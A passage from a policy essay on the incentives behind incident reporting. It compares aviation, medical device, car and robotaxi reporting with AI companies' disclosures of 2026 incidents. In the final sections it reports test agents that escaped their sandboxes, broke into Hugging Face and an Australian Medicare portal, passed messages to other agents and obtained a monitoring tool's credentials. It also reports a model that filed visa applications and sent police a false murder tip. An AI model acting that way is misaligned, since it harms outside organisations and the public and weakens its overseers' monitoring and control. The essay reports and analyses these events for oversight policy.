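The snitch patch gives a firmer figure. Of the 820 en route errors in 1987, seven were "major", meaning that the aircraft came within half a mile of each other horizontally and 500 feet vertically, so there were about 117 errors for each major one. But the ratio depends on the FAA's choice of five miles as the minimum separation. Oster and Zorn ask why it should be five miles rather than 4.5 or 5.5, either of which would have given a different number. The ratio also compares small errors with large ones, not near misses with collisions.

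A ratio of this kind does not show that preventing near misses prevents accidents, which would be true only if the two had the same causes. Tamuz notes that engineers have long assumed that only chance separates near misses from accidents, and cites H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book on industrial accidents. The assumption was right for TWA 514, where two crews misread the same approach. It is less likely to hold for a collection of minor breaches of a five-mile rule.

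### More candour or more danger?

A rise in reports may mean that people have become more honest or that flying has become more dangerous, and a fall is just as ambiguous. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. That 39% drop isn't evidence of a change in the risk of an average flight.

US controllers later got a protected scheme of their own, and they filed far more reports than before, and more candid ones (Rosenkrans, 2012). The better data caused the FAA political trouble. According to a case study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Congress and the travelling public took the growing number of recorded errors as a sign of growing danger, when it largely reflected events that had previously gone undetected or unreported. However, a Transportation Department watchdog pointed out that automatic detections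 had also risen by 39%, which suggested that some of the increase was real (Jansen, 2013). The automatic count is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's candour, but it can also rise because the equipment has improved.

Denmark's figures for private aircraft straying onto runways are similarly hard to interpret. They rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after the regulator campaigned on the subject, and then fell steadily to nine in 2006. Christensen sees a gradual improvement. That is plausible, since the problem was largely confined to one airport with a complicated layout, but pilots may also have lost interest in reporting once the campaign ended.

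Incentives can even create the events that people report. Staten and Umbeck argue in *Close Encounters in the Skies* that a US statute gave controllers reason to fake claims of mental stress and to let aircraft come too close together. ASRS avoids this problem because it pays nothing for a report, and the most a pilot can gain is relief from a penalty.

The system has other limits. NASA doesn't investigate reports independently, although an analyst may phone the reporter before returning the strip. According to an undated article by InvestigateWest, staff fully processed only a fifth of reports, and funding had been flat since 1997. Removing the airline's name protects the reporter but prevents anyone from using the data to correct a fault at that airline. American Airlines set up a separate scheme with its pilots' union and the FAA partly for this reason. Under that scheme, the airline sees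 the details, and the FAA responds to an unintentional violation with a reprimand.

NASA also can't order anyone to act. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The information didn't reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents.

### Who sends the reports

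In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, other civilian pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. Organisations can forward copies from their internal systems, but the accounts come from individuals describing what they saw or did at work.

Some pilots report for reasons other than protection. Tamuz found that some send a few terse lines about a violation, such as leaving their assigned altitude, apparently just to get the waiver. Others admit a violation and explain in detail how it could have caused an accident. A third group describes dangers that involved no violation, so they don't need the waiver. Professional duty presumably accounts for many of these reports. The pilots' union encourages its members to file them, and flying instructors teach students how to use the form.

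Even so, pilots risk unusually little by being candid. They most fear losing their licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away because the FAA issued it. They have little else to lose once NASA has removed the names from their reports. A manufacturer, unlike a pilot, has customers who may leave if it reports a fault, and no regulator can order them to stay.

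## What changes when the reporter makes or sells the product?

A company that makes or sells a product has more to lose from reporting a failure than a pilot does, and it controls most of the evidence that would show it had failed to report. Makers of medical devices, cars and household goods have been legally required to report failures for decades. They file millions of reports, but many are late or omit important information.

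### The pilots' terms, offered to a company

The table applies the reporting condition, r + qD ≤ p(s + D), to a pilot who reports to ASRS and to a company that reports on a product it sells.

| Term | Pilot | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty after reporting, r | The FAA waives the suspension | The regulator can waive the fine but may still order a recall |
| Chance that the report becomes public, q | Close to zero | High, if customers need to know which product is faulty |
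| Other losses from exposure, D | A mark on the record | Lost sales, lawsuits, a lower share price |
| Chance of discovery after silence, p | Depends on radar and other witnesses | Depends partly on records that the company keeps |
| Penalty for silence, s | Falls on the person who decides | Usually falls on shareholders |

Suppose a regulator offered the pilots' terms to the earlier company with the $30 million disclosure cost, after a near miss that has a 2% chance of becoming public. Waiving the $1 million fine is worth $20,000 to the company, the amount it would expect to pay in fines if it stayed silent. The company won't risk $30 million for that, though a pilot will gladly spend an hour on a form for a waiver worth $600.

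Secrecy would help more when the reporter makes or sells the product, but it is harder to provide. NASA can delete the names of the pilot and the airline from a report, and other crews can still learn that a particular landing approach is confusing. But the owner of a car with a dangerous airbag needs to know the make and model. A regulator can warn other developers about a faulty AI agent without naming it, but has to name the agent when telling customers to stop using it.

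The company also has some control over p. Pilots can't switch off the radar, but a company decides what its product records, who investigates a failure, and whether to class it as a malfunction, a misuse or nothing at all. It can also change the product. If the developer in the haulage case updates its agent overnight, an inspector who tests it a week later will find that it leaves stray passwords alone. Unless the company has kept the old version and the log, nobody can show what the agent used to do.

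The same ability to change the product makes an early report more valuable. A pilot who reports a confusing approach chart has to wait for somebody else to redraw it, but a manufacturer can recall or repair what it sold. If a fault injures two people a month, a report that brings the recall forward by six months prevents 12 injuries. But a company can also profit by delaying its report. If it earns $3 million a month from the faulty product, it gains $18 million by reporting six months late, minus any extra damages and fines. The company can also repair the fault without telling anyone, which protects its own customers but not those of a competitor whose product has the same fault.

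### How late are reports on medical devices?

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A 2025 study in The BMJ checked 4,432,548 of these reports, received by the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

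| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The widely quoted total of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports with no usable date. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports whose timing is known. Two-thirds of these late reports were more than five months past the deadline. Lateness was more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%). Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline.

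The study couldn't determine why reports were late. BD, which makes infusion pumps and had some of the highest numbers of late reports, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, not from customer complaints it had been slow to report. The review followed an FDA inspection in March 2020. If BD's account is right, a regulator that punished all late reports equally would punish a company for finally searching its files. But the events had been in BD's own records all along, and BD found them only after an inspection.

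Philips is harder to excuse. In 2021 it recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them was breaking down. The company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive's account of an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica. A federal court ordered Philips to make safety improvements, but neither the company nor its employees had been fined or jailed when the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, published *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, which draws on a December 2025 government audit. The FDA has also used its power to order a device recall only four times since 1990. With enforcement this rare, the pressure to report has to come mainly from the threat of lawsuits, which also gives companies a reason to stay silent.

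Drug makers have a similar record. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that nearly 10% of reports of these events missed a 15-day deadline, and that reports involving a death were more likely to be late. Device reports showed the reverse pattern, with about 7% of death reports demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. It is hard to say which pattern is typical, partly because the manufacturer chooses the category. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an analysis that found companies had filed almost a quarter of device-related deaths as injuries, malfunctions or "other".

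Misclassification can also overstate the harm a device caused. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found only two events classed as deaths in the FDA's reports on devices that use AI, and the reports described both deaths as unrelated to the device. None of these studies can count events that manufacturers never reported, which is a larger problem. Karaca-Mandic makes this point in *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA* (Becker's Hospital Review), adding that a company could escape the drug deadline altogether by classing a serious event as a minor one.

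### Reports that customers couldn't see

For about 20 years, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let some manufacturers report well-known problems in near secrecy, by sending the agency a periodic spreadsheet instead of filing each problem in the public database. The FDA had a reasonable motive. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes about 15 reviewers facing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that a former official called the work "mind-numbing". The agency granted 108 exemptions, according to its device chief, Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

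At least 1.1 million incidents went into the hidden database between 2016 and the KFF article in 2019. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. This is roughly what the reporting condition predicts when q is close to zero. But companies had to report whether or not the reports were made public, so we can't tell from these numbers how much secrecy increased reporting.

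The programme's secrecy hid malfunctions from surgeons and distorted competition. After a stapler jammed during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons and learned that over two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to win over doctors. Medtronic, the market leader in staplers, used the exemption until July 2017. Its main competitor, Ethicon, said it never had, so Ethicon's malfunctions stayed public while many of Medtronic's were hidden.

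The FDA had the stapler reports for years, but it began a safety review only after the KFF article. It ended the programme in 2019 and released the old files. KFF counted 5.7 million reports in them, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the number at more than 6 million. A successor programme still accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but these are public and can't include deaths or serious injuries.

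An AI regulator that promises confidentiality would take on the same responsibility, because if customers and researchers can't see the reports, the regulator's own staff have to notice any pattern of failures and warn people about it. The promise should also cover every competitor, or the companies that get it will have a sales advantage.

### How Honda left out 1,729 claims

Since 2003, carmakers have had to send quarterly "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. These must include every written claim or notice that a possible defect caused a death or injury. Between 2003 and 2014, Honda reported 1,144 of these claims and notices and failed to report 1,729, according to Insurance Journal's *Honda Admits Not Reporting U.S. Claims; Could Face Record Fine* (2014), so the regulator saw about two in five.

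Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) explains how this happened. Staff often left blank the box for the date of a written claim, and the reporting software skipped any record with a blank box. It also skipped claims whose internal fault code had no match on NHTSA's list. These two errors accounted for 431 omissions. The other 1,298 came from Honda's reading of the phrase "notice received by a manufacturer". If a Honda employee investigating a crash obtained the police report, Honda considered that it had not "received" a notice, because it had sought out the document itself.

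None of this proves that anyone meant to deceive NHTSA. Eight of the missing claims involved ruptured Takata airbags, the most dangerous defect of the period, and according to a Honda fact sheet, NHTSA already knew about all eight from other sources. But Honda was slow to correct errors that kept its reported numbers low, and it would probably have fixed a software error sooner if the error had made it overpay customers. An employee noticed a problem in 2011, and nobody followed it up. NHTSA raised the under-reporting in January 2012. Honda did not commission an audit until September 2014, when the Takata investigations had put carmakers under scrutiny, and it told NHTSA of the discrepancies a month later.

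Honda paid $70 million, half for failing to report death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty claims. Each half was the legal maximum of $35 million for a related series of violations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). The first half works out to about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim. The non-financial terms may have mattered more. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required two outside audits of Honda's reporting and made Honda publish them in full, with no right to withhold any part as legally privileged. This addresses the problem of lawyers running an investigation to keep its findings out of reach.

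### When the penalty falls on a person

Companies that make, import or sell household goods in the United States have a stricter deadline. They must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can seek civil fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against those who knowingly fail to report.

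For decades prosecutors hardly used that power. The leading case concerns dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire, made by the Chinese company Gree. In 2021 Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million in the first corporate criminal case under the reporting law. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of the firms that distributed the dehumidifiers in America, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced both to more than three years in prison. They were the first individuals the government had prosecuted for failing to report under that law.

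A manager who protects this year's sales by hiding a failure can leave the company's owners to pay a fine years later, but would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat of prison therefore gives executives something personal to lose, as pilots have. But there has been only one such prosecution in half a century, so managers have little reason to expect another. Personal liability could also discourage them from questioning their engineers closely.

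### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are the closest precedent for AI incident reporting. The product is an AI system, the company has the sensor data, and it can replace the software in a whole fleet within days. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention.

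The agency had learned from its older early warning reports, which are only quarterly, cover deaths only when somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect, and don't identify which cars have automation. Under the order, a crash itself creates the duty to report, whoever was to blame. The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report if the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also rules out Honda's reading of "notice". A company has notice when it receives information in any form, from any internal or external source, whether or not it has verified the facts. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the reporting period would have begun with the engineer's message in the chat channel.

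NHTSA has revised the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after six weeks. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the second amendment, in force from May 2023, added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and changed the definition of "engaged". The new administration then eased the requirements, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes, despite speculation in early 2025 that it would repeal the order. The main changes took effect in June 2025.

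| Situation | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days; for pedestrians and cyclists, only if a vehicle hits them |
| Minor crash of a fully automated vehicle | Report every one monthly | Report monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
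| No crashes this month | File a statement saying so | File nothing |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |

NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written in 2026 to get the order's paperwork approved for another three years, gives sensible reasons for the changes. The agency's staff often took several days to follow up a one-day report, and duplicate reports sometimes caused confusion.

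Two of the changes nonetheless removed checks on honesty. Friesen and Gangadharan's participants reported more accidents when they had to make a statement every time, and NHTSA has dropped its version of that requirement. Duplicate reports were also useful, because the developer's report might include a fact that the operator left out. A company with materially different information must still report it, but it now has to know what the other company left out.

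Under the order, NHTSA publishes the reports, and companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. So q is close to one. The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Whether that is enough depends on p. If reports are always public and carry no fine, the reporting condition becomes

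s ≥ D(1 − p)/p

A crash on a city street usually has witnesses, and often a police report. Suppose a crash would cost a company $30 million in lost business, and there is a 90% chance that NHTSA would hear of it anyway. A fine of $3.3 million is then enough to make hiding the crash unprofitable, and at the maximum daily rate, the fine for a missing report reaches that amount in four months. If the chance of discovery were 20%, the fine would have to be $120 million, which would take almost 12 years to build up. Public reporting is therefore workable for crashes, but the same rules would do much less for an AI failure that only the developer can see. NHTSA's order applies only to physical impacts, so it doesn't cover near misses.

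### Cruise, Tesla and Avride

A company can leave the worst part of an accident out of its report even when there were witnesses. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order required, but did not mention the dragging in that report or in its ten-day update. The dragging was the most important fact for a safety regulator because the robotaxi's software caused it, after a human driver had caused the first impact.

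Cruise's fines were small. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to settle with a California regulator. The other consequences cost far more. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Nobody can say how much of this resulted from the omission rather than from the injury or the cost of running robotaxis. But a company considering leaving something out of a crash report can now see how badly things went for Cruise.

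In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, when most were due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Honda had also blamed its software, and BD its record systems. These explanations may well be true, but a company decides how much to spend on the software that finds reportable events, and it has little commercial reason to make that software good. Tesla has continued to file reports, including four more in July 2026 on crashes involving its automated driving system, one of which it classed as a collision under a remote operator, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

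Companies have also misclassified their systems, listing driver assistance as full automation and the reverse, according to NHTSA's page about the order. The error matters more since the 2025 amendment, because a crash in which a car is towed but there is no injury or airbag deployment is now reportable for a fully automated car but not for one with Level 2 driver assistance.

When companies do report failures, the reports can lead to fixes quickly. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a small company whose vehicles had 16 reported crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One caused a minor injury. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after noticing that the cars changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. By late August, Avride had recalled all 223 affected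 vehicles for a software update. This was an excellent result for the public. But Avride got a federal investigation and unwelcome headlines over mostly trivial crashes, and its reply that crashes per mile had steadily declined got less attention. A promise not to fine Avride for reporting would not have prevented the investigation or the bad publicity.

### Sellers who report readily

Some evidence is more encouraging. NHTSA says in its 2026 request that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the formal report. Most device makers' reports also arrive on time.

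One likely reason is fear of being caught hiding a failure. If customers and courts punish a cover-up more severely than the failure itself, D is larger on the right side of the reporting condition than on the left. Suppose a crash has a 90% chance of coming out, and would cost the company $30 million if reported but $40 million if hidden and then exposed. Silence would cost $36 million on average before any fine, so the company should report even if the regulator publishes everything and has no power to punish. For failures that seldom come out, the gap between the two losses would have to be far larger to make reporting worthwhile.

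A company can't expect to hide a noteworthy crash, so the calls to NHTSA are weak evidence of candour about anything less visible. A prompt call can also be incomplete, as it was when Cruise contacted its regulators within a day.

### Does a shared interest in safety make companies report?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that compliance is sometimes low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It therefore suggests that reporting systems may work better for "common interest risks", which the reporters themselves want the authorities to know about, or when combined with safe harbours and other incentives.

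This is partly right, but a company can want a risk to fall without wanting to be the one that reports it. Danish air traffic controllers always had an interest in preventing collisions, but they reported very little until the law protected them.

A shared interest can be added to the reporting condition. Let G be what the company itself gains when the regulator learns of the failure, for example because a warning prevents a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry. Reporting is then the cheaper choice when

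r + qD ≤ p(s + D) + G

For the company with the $30 million disclosure cost and a 20% chance of exposure, a fully public report costs $23.8 million more than silence. Suppose an industry-wide backlash would cost developers $1 billion in total, and this company would bear a fifth of that. Reporting would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the backlash by about 12 percentage points, which is implausible for a single incident. If only one report in four became public, the gap would shrink to $1.3 million, and a cut of 0.65 percentage points would close it. A common interest in avoiding a backlash can therefore make reporting worthwhile once a regulator has removed most of the disclosure cost, but it is a poor substitute for removing that cost.

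The idea fits some AI risks better than others. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often works on several developers' models. A developer that reports a new jailbreak looks like the victim of an attack and can hope for similar warnings in return. The idea fits the haulage break-in less well, because a developer that reports it alone will look worse than the nine others whose agents behave the same way.

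A regulator could reduce that disadvantage by questioning all ten at once. NHTSA can legally order any company to answer specific questions, and it used that power to create the crash-reporting order. An AI regulator with the same authority could ask every developer whether its agents had ever used passwords they found. No company would then stand out for answering, and one that wanted to hide a break-in would have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing. But the regulator wouldn't know the question was worth asking unless at least one company had first reported without being asked.

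## What did AI companies disclose about the incidents of 2026, and when?

From July 2026 onwards, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in when OpenAI acknowledged its part in it, a day after realising it was involved. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website and nobody outside the company noticed, OpenAI took a month to tell the government and left it to the prime minister to tell the public. In the other known cases, disclosure depended less clearly on whether outsiders had already noticed the breach.

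The dates in the table come from the companies' own statements, documents presented to Australia's parliament and press reports. A dash means none of these sources contains the information.

| What happened | Who found it | When the company knew | When a government learned | When the public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | OpenAI told the EU, no date | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | An internal alert that matched Hugging Face's findings |
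| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Independent researchers | – | No formal report to the EU | 11 September, from the researchers | The researchers' account |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister | OpenAI's review of old test runs, then the prime minister's statement |
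| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | – | – | – | After nearly two months | A question from *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic agents compromised at least three organisations during tests | Anthropic | – | – | July | Anthropic's own decision, soon after the Hugging Face news |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications and sent police a false murder tip | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic's own decision |

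The column on when the company knew is the most important for judging candour and the hardest to check. Outsiders can establish when an email arrived, but they mostly have to rely on the company's account of when its staff discovered the problem.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

The Hugging Face case has the fullest record because OpenAI published a long technical report on it in August. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to and using a company system to leave messages for other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They closed the holes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents got out again the next day.

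Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the following day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

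OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, but some of its staff had known for eight weeks that agents were escaping. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If a reporting deadline starts when a company "becomes aware" of a failure, it therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. If the failure is agents escaping a test, and any employee's knowledge counts, as it does under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the reporting period starts in late May. If it starts only when senior managers understand what has happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

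The escapes in May and June were near misses, at least for Hugging Face. A duty to report them could have given a regulator more than six weeks' notice. The regulator could then have asked whether the tests should continue at all, a question that OpenAI's on-call staff considered and decided themselves. If the tests had continued, the notice might not have prevented further escapes, since OpenAI's own engineers closed the holes they found in July and the agents soon found another. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

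Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents also read 956 secrets held on OpenAI's own systems, including login details for the tool behind the June alert. Constantin doesn't suggest that the agents used them to hide anything. But a company's reports can't be more accurate than its knowledge of its own operations, and the agents had obtained login details for one of the tools that supplied that knowledge.

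### A month's wait, then a public inbox

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered the breach when the one at Hugging Face led it to review billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament.

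OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, at least six weeks after OpenAI documented it. Between the email and the announcement, officials investigated and worried that OpenAI might make an announcement before they were ready.

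OpenAI sent its message to the address an outside researcher would use to warn the agency about a hole in its website. It said that its own model had found and used the hole, but the message went to people who fix websites, when somebody also had to decide what to do about OpenAI. OpenAI may have missed a better opportunity to raise the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention it, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

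The email may also have been wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the model took login credentials. If so, OpenAI either learned more after sending the email or missed something in its first review. OpenAI maintains that its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any agency.

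OpenAI told two of the four agencies, Services Australia and the Victorian health department, on 10 September. It told a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day after Albanese's announcement.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response. It promised credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence and a taskforce of outside Australian experts, who are to propose better rules for reporting such cases by the end of the year. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

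### Should a company finish investigating first?

OpenAI said it delayed for a month because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. It conceded that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

The message that OpenAI eventually sent was five paragraphs long and offered further evidence on request, so it looks much like the preliminary report that OpenAI could have sent in August. There were some reasons to wait, since reviewing billions of runs is slow, a hasty report can be wrong, and a government that receives dozens of false alarms may stop reading them. But a flaw that OpenAI knew about stayed in a government server for another four weeks, and somebody with worse intentions might have found it in that time. Services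 Australia was already working on repairs by 14 September, three days after its staff saw the email.

OpenAI had acted much faster in July. When its responders found that agents had exploited a flaw in software made by another company, JFrog, they told JFrog the next day. Reporting that flaw did OpenAI little harm, whereas in the Medicare report OpenAI admitted that its own agent had broken into a government website. The difference in speed fits the reporting condition, although the JFrog flaw was also easier to describe and OpenAI was still using the software.

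A company can avoid the question of timing by deciding that an event doesn't need to be disclosed. OpenAI judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". This may well have been right, since the files that the agents downloaded there appear to have been public. But the agents had also tried to get around the site's access controls, which is what a safety regulator would want to know. Like Honda deciding when it had "received" a notice, OpenAI was interpreting a threshold when the answer affected its own reputation, but OpenAI had also written the threshold itself.

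### RubyGems, Gemini and Anthropic

Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident on 11 September. They reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, though the EU's AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the same office, but not another case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Whether the law required a report in any of these cases is disputed.

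The public learned even less about Gemini, and learned it later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies privately in the meantime, which would have let them protect themselves but given no warning to other developers with similar agents.

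Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it didn't name. Meta made a similar admission about its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's incomplete first scan showed that even a company willing to publish its failures can undercount them.

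The visa applications are the best example of a company reporting something that outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted one application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, contacted the State Department on 8 October and published an account the next day. The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said that the model had not hacked any of its systems. In its public account, Anthropic confirmed that a model had also sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

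The State Department already had 20 odd applications on file and the police had a tip about a murder, but presumably neither knew that an AI model under test had sent them. Only Anthropic could make that connection. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, both cases left a record but failed at the stage where somebody recognises an AI failure.

The White House response offered little encouragement to the next company in that position. Officials described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and demanded that Anthropic tell the public as well as the organisations affected. They then announced that immediate disclosure was "not optional" for any AI company, but did not specify a penalty. Anthropic later changed how it runs its tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

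### Did it matter whether outsiders knew?

OpenAI seems to have disclosed the Hugging Face incident faster and more fully because outsiders already knew about it. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly have stayed silent for long. It went public within a day and published its technical report about five weeks later, including the warnings its staff had missed. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. The security firm CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can keep findings out of court, but OpenAI still published a detailed account.

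When only the company knew about an incident, the public waited six weeks to hear about the Medicare breach and one to two and a half weeks to hear about the visa applications. The first accounts were also less detailed. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was short and may have been wrong about the credentials, and Anthropic did not name most of the agencies.

But the Hugging Face break-in was also the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, and a company might respond faster to a serious failure regardless of who knew about it. The RubyGems and Gemini cases don't fit the pattern well. OpenAI replied to the RubyGems researchers, but disputed their most serious claim and gave far less than a full account. In the Gemini case, the outside laboratory running the test may have known what had happened, but the public still didn't find out for nearly two months. A laboratory that needs a company's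 permission to test its models may be reluctant to expose the company's failures, so an outsider's knowledge probably helps most when the outsider is independent or is the victim.

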